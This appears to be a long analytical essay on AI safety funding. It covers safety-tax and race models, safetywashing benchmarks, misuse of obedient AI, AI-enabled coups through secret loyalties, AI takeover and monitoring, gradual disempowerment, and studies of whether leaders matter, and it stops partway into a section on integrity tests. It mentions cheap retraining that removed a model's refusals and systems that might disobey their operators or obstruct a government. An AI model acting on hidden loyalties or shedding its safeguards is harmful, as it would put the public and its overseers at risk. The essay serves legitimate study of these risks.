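Some safety work earns a company money by protecting its brand and preventing accidents that lead to lawsuits or new regulation. A company that cares only about profit will keep spending on such work until another dollar spent on it would earn no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. If a donor then pays for $10 million of the same work, the company can cut its own safety budget by $10 million and spend the savings on capabilities. The amount of safety work would then be unchanged, and the donor would have subsidised faster development.

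This equilibrium argument is strongest against methods that a company would have developed itself a few months later. Anthropic's cheap automated researchers have probably increased the number of such methods. The argument is weak against work that earns a company nothing, such as research on verifying an international treaty, or methods for systems so much more advanced than today's that no customer is asking for them yet.

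Even when outside funders pay for commercially useful work, a company is unlikely to cut its own budget by as much as they spend. It may not trust outsiders' work enough to stop doing its own. Published methods also reach companies that would never have paid for them. Researchers who care about severe risks may be more likely than those paid to raise a score to notice when a repair merely hides a fault.

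The argument includes no measurement of how much companies cut their own safety work when outsiders fund it, but the most harm this could do can be roughly estimated. Anthropic put about 6% of its research compute into safety in one week of 2026, according to company figures cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). If outsiders replaced all of that work and Anthropic moved the compute to capabilities, capability research would get about 6% more compute. Progress would then be about 3% faster, assuming, as Gan does, that research speed grows with the square root of compute. For a company with a budget like Anthropic's, replacing its own safety work would therefore do more harm by wasting the grant than by speeding up capabilities.

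### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety scores improve whenever a company builds a bigger model, even if no one works on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how common this is by comparing 26 chat models. It combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, using a statistical method that finds the scale on which the models differ most. That scale captured about 71% of the variation between models. The paper then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability.

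A correlation of 100% would mean that the models ranked in the same order on capability and safety, and a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on safety. For comparison, the tests of general ability had a mean correlation of about 68%, and Ren and colleagues counted anything under 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
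| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, as a testbed for supervising stronger AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to break the rules | −31% |
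| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's own opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half the safety benchmarks they examined mostly tracked capability. They call it "safetywashing" to present capability gains as safety gains, and they name grant applications as one source of it. When a funder pays for safety, researchers have a motive to describe ordinary capabilities work as safety work. A donor can ask applicants how strongly any benchmark they propose to improve on correlates with capability.

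A high correlation suggests that bigger models would have brought the improvement anyway, so a grant for it makes little difference even when the quality being improved, such as truthfulness or moral knowledge, is important. Problems with a negative correlation are more promising, because they get worse as models improve. But a low or negative correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark measures anything useful. Ren and colleagues compared different models, so their results can't show whether a particular technique makes a given model safer. The study also left out areas without well-established benchmarks, such as transparency.

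The study's models are now far behind the leading ones, and newer benchmarks give different results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents and found an unstable correlation between capability and misalignment scores, which was −0.45 across the first 21 models but only −0.16 after the panel grew to 40.

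Models of similar ability from different companies also differed in safety. After adjusting for capability, *Safety, or Just Capability?* attributes between a third and somewhat over half of the variation in safety rankings to the company that made the model. Companies' choices therefore seem to affect safety a good deal, and bigger models aren't automatically safer. But the comparison can't show whether the differences between companies come from better leaders or better methods.

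### The climber argument

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could be dangerous even if they work and cost nothing. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher but would not stop her from falling eventually, so a friend should refuse and let her break an ankle now rather than her neck later. The version for AI has four premises:

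1. AI will at some point fail badly, in an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues don't apply this to sterilising scalpels or to aircraft maintenance checklists, because those measures don't obviously make scalpels or aircraft more dangerous over time.

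Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to this. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability ("bottlenecking"). Safety requires precision that destruction doesn't, so each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last (the "perfection barrier"). And if AI itself helps to keep safety level with danger, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a brief lapse is enough for disaster ("equilibrium fluctuation").

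Another reply is to limit the damage a failure does, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues think the same obstacles apply, and add that nobody can undo deaths. They allow that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea, since the climber could also grab them during a fall. Some technical safety work resembles the handles. For example, a monitor that cuts off a misbehaving agent makes failures both rarer and less harmful.

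Cappelen and colleagues use "holism" for replies that look beyond the first failure. For example, people may learn from it, the benefits of AI may outweigh it, or further disasters may follow whatever anyone does. To illustrate the last possibility, they imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, where nobody would leave the village undefended just to keep the first attack small.

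That example shows a weakness in the argument, because a fall ends the climber's climb, whereas AI companies went back to work within weeks of the break-ins of 2026. Suppose that without a safety measure AI soon kills 10,000 people, and that with it there is some chance of a later failure that kills 10 million. If the early disaster would prevent the later one, the measure saves lives on average only if it keeps the chance of the later failure below 0.1%. But if companies carry on after the early disaster, 10,000 people die and the larger failure can still happen.

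Cappelen and colleagues reply that destroying the village might prompt the town to protect itself. So withholding safety measures helps only if people learn enough from small disasters to avoid big ones. But they also argue, against critics who rely on such learning, that human and organisational bottlenecks may make learning too slow.

A milder argument about warning signs applies even if failure isn't certain. Accidents alarm companies and governments, which then put more effort into safety, but that effort fades as accidents become rarer. Research that prevents small accidents now might therefore weaken precautions later. Some people who find this persuasive would develop methods for containing AI but not use them until systems are able to take over.

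The Hugging Face break-in shows that an accident can prompt companies and Congress to act. But nobody can ensure that accidents will be alarming yet harmless, or be sure of recognising when to release the safety methods that were held back. Tests that reveal faults alarm people without an accident.

### A small model of speed and safety

How much of a safety gain goes into speed depends on how much a developer gains by moving faster. The following model is an illustration, with no data behind it. A developer chooses a speed of development, v. Its safety knowledge is k, and the hazard, or the risk of catastrophe per year, is v/k. The number L is the weight the developer gives to harm, b is the size of the rewards for speed, and a, which must be below 1, describes how slowly those rewards run out. The developer picks v to maximise

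b × v^a / a − L × v / k

or, when a = 0, b × ln v − L × v / k. At the best speed, going slightly faster adds as much reward as weighted harm, so b × v^(a−1) = L/k. Solving for v and dividing by k gives the hazard:

v/k = (b/L)^(1/(1−a)) × k^(a/(1−a))

If k doubles, each unit of extra speed adds half as much hazard, and the developer accelerates until the reward for extra speed has halved too. When a = 0, the developer goes twice as fast, which cancels the safety gain. When a = 0.5, the developer goes four times as fast and the hazard doubles. The table shows the effects of quadrupling knowledge or the weight on harm.

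| a | Rewards for speed | Speed if k quadruples | Hazard if k quadruples | Hazard if L quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Run out quickly | 2 times as high | Half | Half |
| 0 | Run out steadily | 4 times as high | Unchanged | A quarter |
| 0.5 | Run out slowly | 16 times as high | 4 times as high | One sixteenth |

Raising L lowers the hazard in every row, which is the simplest argument for steering funding. The model doesn't estimate how much money it takes to raise L, and a grant that fails to raise L doesn't lower the hazard.

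A speed limit restores the value of safety knowledge. When a = 0.5 and b, L and k all equal 1, speed and hazard are both 1. If k then doubles, an unrestricted developer speeds up to 4 and the hazard rises to 2, but if a law holds speed at 1, the hazard falls to 0.5. The limit must be lower than the speed the developer would otherwise choose, which is 4 here, so a limit of 10 would change nothing.

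Weak rules can even be harmful. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. If the law sets a low safety standard for the final product, the first company can cut its own safety spending because the specialist will meet the standard anyway. The product can then be less safe than it would be without the law.

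A less careful rival can also cancel the benefit of one developer's restraint. If a = 0, each developer's hazard is b/L. A careful developer with L = 4 and a rival with L = 1, both with b = 1, create hazards of 0.25 and 1, for a total of 1.25. If the careful developer doubles its L to 8, the total falls only to 1.125. If its slower progress also shifts enough business to the rival to raise the rival's b by an eighth, the total returns to 1.25.

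These figures are all risks per year, which may make the offset look worse than it is. If the danger ends once AI reaches a certain level, the total risk on the way there matters more, and a developer that goes twice as fast is exposed for half as long. In this model, the shorter exposure cancels out the higher yearly risk. Total risk then depends only on k, so better knowledge always lowers it. Faster development would still leave less time to find other problems, which is Dai's worry.

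### What the published models add

In the best-known formal model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), safety that slows a team only a little leads to a more hopeful result than the title suggests. The model has n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

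If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If each of the two teams knows its own capability, however, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a more recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which also counts against having more competitors because dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

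Armstrong and colleagues did not include safety research, but its effect can be worked out from their formula. If safety research halved the safety tax, a team's score would become c − s/2. Teams would then rank as if μ had doubled, and the risk for five teams would fall from 80% to 60%. In this model, a lower safety tax doesn't encourage teams to cut corners, because it also shrinks the lead they gain by doing so. The model leaves out a good deal, since it assumes that the race happens in a single step, that no government intervenes, and that systems built by the losers do no harm.

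Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) are less hopeful in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. In their model, a company that takes more risk gets a better product as well as a lead over rivals. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* how this could cancel the safety benefit of a breakthrough. A new method makes a system of given performance safer, but it also lets a company get more performance for the same risk, and competition can push companies to use the entire gain that way.

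The exception is a company that already performs about as well as it can, because further gains would be too expensive for it to trade added safety for performance. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be in this position, so small improvements may help most with them. Somewhat careful companies have room to speed up, and only very large improvements are sure to make them safer. In the model, a breakthrough can even raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. The group also notes that the model ignores any safety work that makes higher performance possible.

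In Modeling Cooperation's example, every company learns how to make its systems safer, but some may not use what they learn. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, an essay about the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that reckless companies may reject even convincing safety research for financial reasons. If careful companies adopt it and take on the safety tax, they may fall behind. The reckless companies would then have more influence over the outcome than if the research had never appeared.

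*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, one author's summary of a model developed with Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, defines the safety tax in terms of budgets. Developers divide their spending between safety and performance, so each dollar spent on safety makes them less competitive. The full paper, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), models the effect of subsidising one developer. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors usually makes the world safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes it less safe. A donor who wants to back the most responsible company therefore needs to know how much more responsible it is than its competitors. The result about subsidies also assumes that safety-conscious developers are those that believe safety is harder to achieve, which is different from caring more about harm.

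Unlike these models, the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets companies watch one another and respond over time. It has two firms, each of which can pause or race at any moment. Safety advances at a steady pace, and there is no danger until the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever.

Suppose that the firms are level, that racing together raises each firm's profits by 20% a year, and that safety advances at half the top speed of AI development. If the hazard beyond the safety line is constant, both firms do better by staying behind the line than by racing together when that hazard is at least 10% a year. If safety advances at 80% of top speed, a hazard of 4% is enough. Faster safety progress makes restraint more attractive because firms give up less profit by holding back. Research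 that makes it less dangerous to cross the line makes restraint less attractive, and when the hazard is low enough, racing is the only equilibrium. A successful safety grant could therefore encourage either restraint or racing, depending on which kind of research it funds.

Even if safety research advances very fast, firms may still race because each expects the other to. Transparency helps, because hidden progress lets a firm build a lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that knowledge of capabilities raised the risk, but in their model no team could react to what another did. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms cannot influence the pace of safety research and care only about their own profits. A firm that also cared about harm to the public would find restraint easier.

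Evidence about how people behave in such races is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a two-player game in which players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. Governments may be tempted in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who can't accept falling behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, though this is a prediction, not a finding. A donor who makes the leader more careful could also make the runner-up less careful, if the gap between them narrows enough for the runner-up to compete for the lead.

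Gan's model leaves out the rivals' choices and has a regulator divide one company's compute between capability research, safety research and customers. It starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans lose control. Gan assumes that 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers.

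The regulator then moves compute from customers to safety, reducing the services that customers would have received over the 18 months by up to 11.5%. Spread evenly over that period, the extra compute would raise the safety share to about 15%. Using more of it early is better because knowledge gained early protects against all the later hazards. Doing so lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Neither case delays any capability.

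There is no risk offset in these results because the regulator fixes the speed of development, as the speed limit does in the small model. The risk levels come from the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than data, and Gan assumes the danger ends after the 18 months. The company has no aims of its own, and its rivals appear only as a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. A real regulator would also have to check that compute labelled as safety research was not advancing capabilities, which Gan admits is hard.

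## Risks that remain when AI obeys its operators

Gan's calculation covers only the risk that people lose control of AI. Even if technical safety work removed that risk and every AI system did what its operators intended, somebody would still decide what the systems do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists catastrophes that could still follow, meaning events at least as bad as 100 million deaths. A few people could use obedient systems to dominate everyone else, or societies could gradually hand over their affairs to AI without anyone planning it. These risks rest on different assumptions, so doubting one gives a donor little reason to dismiss the others.

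### Obedient systems in the wrong hands

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they make a system more predictable and useful for everyone, including people who want to kill. Such people can do little with a powerful system that ignores instructions or drifts from a long plan. Users may trick a system into breaking its rules, while designers, or anyone who steals the model, can retrain it for their own ends.

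| Technique | How it could help misuse | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback, including RLHF | Makes a system more helpful and honest, even on dangerous subjects, and can overwrite earlier safety training | Users who get past the safeguards, and anyone able to retrain the model |
| Representation engineering | Can make a model less honest or more power-seeking, as well as the reverse | Anyone with access to the model's internal workings |
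| Corrigibility, or keeping a system open to correction | Leaves the system open to new and harmful goals | Whoever controls the corrections |

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung largely exempt robustness research, which keeps a system's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs. It could block jailbreaks without giving anyone a new way to direct the system. They also consider AI control promising, meaning safeguards, such as monitoring, that should work even if a system tries to get around them.

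A small amount of further training can remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests while leaving its abilities in place. In 2023 the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model, which made it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. This weakens the objection that companies use the same feedback techniques to teach models to refuse such requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a model with no training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous to begin with.

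They reject the stronger claim that aligned AI is open to misuse by definition. If developers aligned a system with the interests of everyone it could affect, it would have nobody left to exploit. But somebody else could later use the same techniques to align it with narrower interests. Partial success at alignment could even be the worst outcome, if it gave malicious users enough control to do great harm but didn't stop the system from pursuing dangerous aims of its own.

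For misuse to end in catastrophe, a malicious person must get access to a system, defeat its safeguards, obtain useful help and turn that help into mass harm. With biological weapons, the last step is the most likely to fail because it takes laboratory skill and equipment. Two studies from 2024, on models now long out of date, found no significant difference between attack plans made with a language model and plans made with the internet alone. Later company tests found that models had become more useful for such work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define AGI as able to do whatever a team of experts can, which removes the laboratory problem by definition. Cyberattacks need no laboratory, so the last step is easier. GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating concerned cyberattacks.

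The argument's proponents call it "necessarily speculative". They don't conclude that anyone should abandon alignment, which may lower the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of misuse. But they prefer measures that reduce both risks, such as independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm, and a requirement that suppliers of computing power check who their customers are. A government that simply spent much more on alignment research would still face the trade-off between them.

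### Nielsen's case against alignment as the goal

Nielsen (2025) thinks in *ASI existential risk* that the field has mistaken a subsidiary goal for the main one. He compares the field to a swimmer with weak arms who trains for the Olympics by lifting weights. Stronger arms help at first, but a swimmer who thinks only about arms will eventually swim worse. In his view, the main danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines wield it.

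Nielsen's central worry is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. Candidates include engineered viruses, simple nuclear bombs and mirror bacteria, which might escape immune defences because their molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones. If such a recipe exists, systems far better than people at science would find it sooner. One company's well-behaved AI could refuse to reveal it, but armies, criminals and enthusiasts for uncensored models would have other AIs. Nielsen uses fire to show that immense destruction can be cheap, which many people feel is impossible. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, and in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on protection against fire and still lost $55 billion to it.

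Nielsen calls most alignment work "market-supplied safety" because companies would pay for it anyway. RLHF, for example, helped make ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market. Nobody makes similar profits from governing dangerous technologies or defending against them. He therefore asks whether a piece of work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, and he nearly always prefers work that builds capacity elsewhere.

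The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence ends up in charge of everything, its alignment matters most. Nielsen replied that alignment could be vital and more work on it could still be a poor use of the next hour or dollar. Like the equilibrium argument, this reply is weak for faults that customers would never notice, the faults that sceptics of current alignment methods fear most.

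Whether recipes for ruin exist is also a matter of intuition. Nielsen says an acquaintance he respects thought them extremely unlikely, and admits that neither could prove his case. If they do exist, his test counts against some funding for better decision-makers as well as much technical work. For example, a donor who helps to put a conscientious director on the board of a leading AI company may make that company more trusted and so more powerful. By contrast, paying for laboratories to screen orders for synthetic DNA makes society safer without aligning any AI or improving any decision-maker. Nielsen doesn't claim to have a complete plan, and says he wishes he knew what the alternative to alignment work was.

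### A small group that needs no accomplices

People who want to seize power have needed soldiers to obey them and officials to run the country afterwards, and either group may refuse. In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the protection this provides. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into systems that other people then adopt. A few people could also gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems for planning, hacking and weapons design.

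In the simplest version of an AI-enabled coup, one company or government gets well ahead in AI, a few people at the top gain sole command of its best systems, and the army and the ministries come to depend on those systems. Those few people then order the systems to seize power, and the systems obey. The step most likely to fail is gaining control of physical force. The head of an AI company commands no troops, so the plot works only if a military puts the company's systems in charge of weapons or networks without checking whom they obey. A head of state who already commands an army can skip this step. Nobody has yet attempted such a coup, so the argument rests on what past coups required and what AI may be able to replace.

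The coup scenario also assumes that the AI systems are obedient. If they weren't, a human coup could turn into an AI takeover, because plotters who couldn't recruit people to oversee the systems would have to trust the systems to obey.

Some ways of preventing the public from misusing AI make a coup easier. Letting only one or two companies build systems that can design viruses, instead of a dozen, might reduce the risk of misuse, but it concentrates power in whoever runs those systems. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, says that many people worried about human extinction favour intense concentration of power. MacAskill would rather distribute power widely, because he thinks any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views and, with no equals to argue with, would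 be less likely to correct them.

Rules that spread authority may reduce the risk of a coup more than choosing better people does. Suppose five people each have enough access to stage a coup alone, and each has a 2% chance of trying. The chance that at least one of them tries is about 10%. Replacing all five with people half as likely to try would lower it to about 5%. If a coup instead required any three of the original five, and they decided independently, the chance would fall below 0.01%. These numbers are invented, and real plotters persuade one another, so the actual benefit of the rule would be smaller. But even if persuasion made a three-person coup a hundred times more likely, the chance would be under 1%, still lower than the 5% from replacing all five people.

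### Losing influence without a villain

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without any AI disobeying or any person acting maliciously. The paper argues that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending, which depends heavily on wages, makes up about 70%. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which gave rulers reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

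If AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, firms that replace their staff will outcompete those that don't. Workers will stop training for jobs that seem likely to disappear, which will make them even easier to replace. As wages shrink, firms will earn less from households and more from other firms' AI systems. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will depend less on its citizens' consent. People may also come to rely on AI for news, advice and companionship, so that AI systems increasingly shape what they believe and want.

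In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but no longer influence what the economy is for. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses bid up land and energy prices until people can't afford to live.

AI could displace workers even if every system were perfectly aligned with its operator. A retailer's AI might recommend replacing the sales staff, and the retailer's competitors would get the same advice from theirs. There might be little early warning. In one simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse only later, before automation is complete. To prevent the collapse, politicians would have to restrain AI during a boom.

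The weakest step in this argument is the one from economic decline to political helplessness. People who lose their jobs still have votes, and a majority facing poverty has good reason to tax or restrict AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies will use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and that the new laws will make them richer still. This explains how a political response could fail, but it doesn't show that failure is inevitable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that technology advances without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt that advance, for example by bringing a government hostile to AI into office.

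If gradual loss of control is a real danger, ordinary safety work can do little about it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as unintentional, with many contributors and no single defining event. A company can't test a model for it before release, and no single launch causes it. The paper recommends putting much of the effort into managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can still meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people have lost and to study how societies of AI systems behave. They also write that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

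### How far better decision-makers would help

Better leaders help most against a coup, because few people can stage one and their intentions matter a great deal. A trustworthy company head won't build a secret loyalty into a model, and a trustworthy general will ask whether someone else has. Good leaders can also reduce misuse by the public if they pay for safeguards, refuse suspicious customers and delay risky releases, but they can't do much about models that other companies publish or criminals steal.

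Better decision-makers help least against gradual disempowerment, because those who hold back lose ground to competitors who don't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the usual case for racing to build AGI with invented payoffs for two countries. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

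Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs don't fit a race to build AGI, since the winner would also suffer from the accidents and wars that racing makes more likely. But the payoffs do fit a company deciding whether to replace its staff with AI, because the company would save a lot of money immediately and add very little to humanity's loss of influence. A chief executive who keeps people in charge out of principle may lose customers to a rival.

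A law that binds every company would change those payoffs, and legislators are decision-makers too. Funding better decision-makers may therefore still help, but more through the rules it produces than through any one leader's character. The rules would have to cover several countries, because governments that protect human jobs may fear falling behind governments that don't.

### Systems that refuse to help seize power

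Technical work can directly address the risk of a coup. Developers can train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, and auditors can check them for hidden loyalties. If the training works, an army of these systems would be as hard to turn against a country as an army of principled soldiers.

MacAskill sees the dispositions that developers give AI systems as one of the most important and neglected influences on the future. He describes a range of possible systems, from a tool that, like a hammer, serves harmless and harmful uses equally well, to an AI with goals entirely its own, which helps people only if it is paid or happens to want to. He favours something in between, with broadly prosocial drives but no particular moral doctrine to promote. These dispositions would matter most in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis or an attempted power grab, or when AI helps design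 its successors.

However, a system that can refuse its developers' orders is harder to correct if its judgement is bad. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an AGI with stable goals and a lot of independence could resist most attempts to misuse it, but more independence also makes misalignment more dangerous. A constitutional crisis is often a dispute about who holds lawful authority, so a system might obstruct the legitimate government in good faith. Refusals would also do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because each step is legal.

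Someone also has to order the training that makes AI systems refuse to help with a power grab. MacAskill notes that a handful of people inside a few companies currently decide how AI systems behave, and they are among the people the refusals are supposed to restrain. A leader who planned to seize power wouldn't order that training, or would keep an unrestricted copy for private use. Auditors who saw only the public version would miss that copy.

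A technical restriction that stops AI from helping anyone seize power still depends on decision-makers, but it requires less of them. A reasonably decent leader who doesn't want to seize power but fears that a rival or successor might has a selfish reason to restrict everyone. If the company publishes the restriction and lets outsiders test for it, later leaders can't easily remove it without engineers or auditors noticing. The company then needs a well-meaning leader when it adopts the restriction, and afterwards it needs people who will object if someone removes it.

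Large customers could also insist on audits for hidden loyalties. A defence ministry, for example, could refuse to buy any system that independent auditors hadn't checked, though this wouldn't help if the head of state were planning a coup. MacAskill thinks that several democracies writing an AI's principles together would be less likely to make it loyal to one head of state. Any one of them might become authoritarian, but he thinks it unlikely that all would.

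Donors can fund methods for auditing AI systems for secret loyalties before any company or ministry asks for them. Ordinary customers have little reason to demand such tests, so Nielsen's complaint about market-supplied safety hardly applies to this work. Auditors would still need access to the systems that leaders themselves use, and only those leaders, or a law that binds them, can grant it.

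## Whether integrity can be recognised and whether it lasts in power

Some donors want to put people of integrity in charge instead of paying for more research, because leaders can refuse to let auditors in. This works only if who leads an organisation affects what it does, funders can recognise integrity before someone gains power, and that integrity lasts once they have it. Researchers have studied all three conditions, but mostly in heads of state, ordinary employees and students, and rarely in people who run AI companies.

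### How much one leader changes

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) measured the effect of national leaders on economic growth. They studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of these deaths doesn't depend on the economy, whereas recessions can force leaders out of office. Their data covered 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. They found 57 such deaths with enough data, and compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after.

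Growth fluctuates anyway, so they asked whether it changes more than usual when a leader dies. If yearly growth varies randomly with standard deviation σ, the difference between two averages over T years has a variance of 2σ²/T. Suppose that a leader who is one standard deviation better than average adds θ percentage points of growth a year. If successive leaders' abilities are unrelated, a change of leader adds 2θ² to the variance. The ratio of the total to what chance alone would produce is

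J = 1 + T × θ²/σ²

Jones and Olken measured J at 1.31. With T at five years and σ at 6 points, θ is about 1.5 points of growth a year, enough to make a country a third richer after 20 years than it would otherwise be. They also repeated the comparison for a period five or six years earlier, when no leader had died, and found no unusual change.

Economic growth rose after some leaders' deaths and fell after others, and the average change was close to zero. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. A new leader tends to make a large difference but is as likely to be worse as better, so a donor would need to be able to choose leaders well.

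The effect was concentrated in autocracies, where θ was 2.1 points, and was strongest under autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. Deaths of democratic leaders made no detectable difference, but the sample included only 22 of them, so Jones and Olken could have missed a modest effect. If companies resemble countries in this respect, a founder who controls most of an AI company's votes matters more than a chief executive whom the board can dismiss.

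Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, reached nearly the same estimate by another method. They calculated how much of the variation in growth could be explained by who was in power, then shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served and calculated it again. Only three of 1,000 shuffled orders explained at least as much as the true one. They attribute about 24% of the variation in growth within countries to differences between leaders and, like Jones and Olken, find a larger effect in autocracies. William Easterly and Steven Pennings dispute that difference between autocracies and democracies. In their analysis, leaders' contributions vary at least as much in democracies, and growth in autocracies is more erratic for other reasons.

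Easterly and Pennings also point out in *Leader Value Added* that evidence about leaders in general reveals little about any particular leader, but a donor has to choose a particular one. These studies all measured growth, not integrity, so they can't show that honest leaders get better results.

The evidence on company bosses is weaker. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed just over 500 executives who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American firms. If an executive buys many companies at one firm and again at the next, the habit is probably the executive's own. After allowing for differences between firms and years, Bertrand and Schoar found that the executives' identities explained, on average, over four more percentage points of the variation in firms' policies and performance. The increase was 11 points for the number of acquisitions and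 about 5 for research spending.

Bertrand and Schoar don't claim that the executives caused these differences, because firms don't hire at random. A board that has already decided to expand may choose someone known for acquisitions. Similarly, a board that has already decided to slow down may look for a cautious chief executive. A donor who helped it find one would have changed little.

Markus Fitza has a more basic objection to a related group of studies, which estimate how much of the variation in firms' profitability is due to their chief executives. In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (2014), Fitza replaced the real profit figures with random numbers and ran the usual analysis. It still attributed 13.3% of the variation to chief executives, compared with 17.7% for the real figures. The method estimates a separate effect for each chief executive,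 and many of those estimates are noise because each is based on only a few years of data. Fitza concluded that only 4% to 5% of the variation was clearly more than chance.

Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, replied that a standard correction for the number of estimated effects removes the false result. Using a different statistical model, they attributed about 22% of the variation in real profitability to chief executives and 0.1% of the variation in random numbers. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that the effect is still mostly chance under more realistic assumptions about luck.

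Luck in business can last for years, as when a firm happens to own a product that becomes popular. Berry and Fowler's shuffling keeps each chief executive's years together, so it captures this kind of luck, which random numbers that change every year do not. Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives systematically affect how their firms perform.

However, profit is a poor guide to what matters to a donor concerned about AI. A chief executive who cancels a risky release may barely change profits. Bertrand and Schoar's results on company policies are therefore more relevant than the dispute over performance, although they can't separate a boss's influence from the board's choice of boss.

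### Measuring integrity before someone has power

Employers have tried for decades to measure integrity with questionnaires. Some include direct questions about theft and rule-breaking, while others use traits such as reliability to estimate honesty. Researchers judge these tests by their validity, the correlation between people's scores and their later conduct, where 0 means no predictive power and 1 means perfect prediction.

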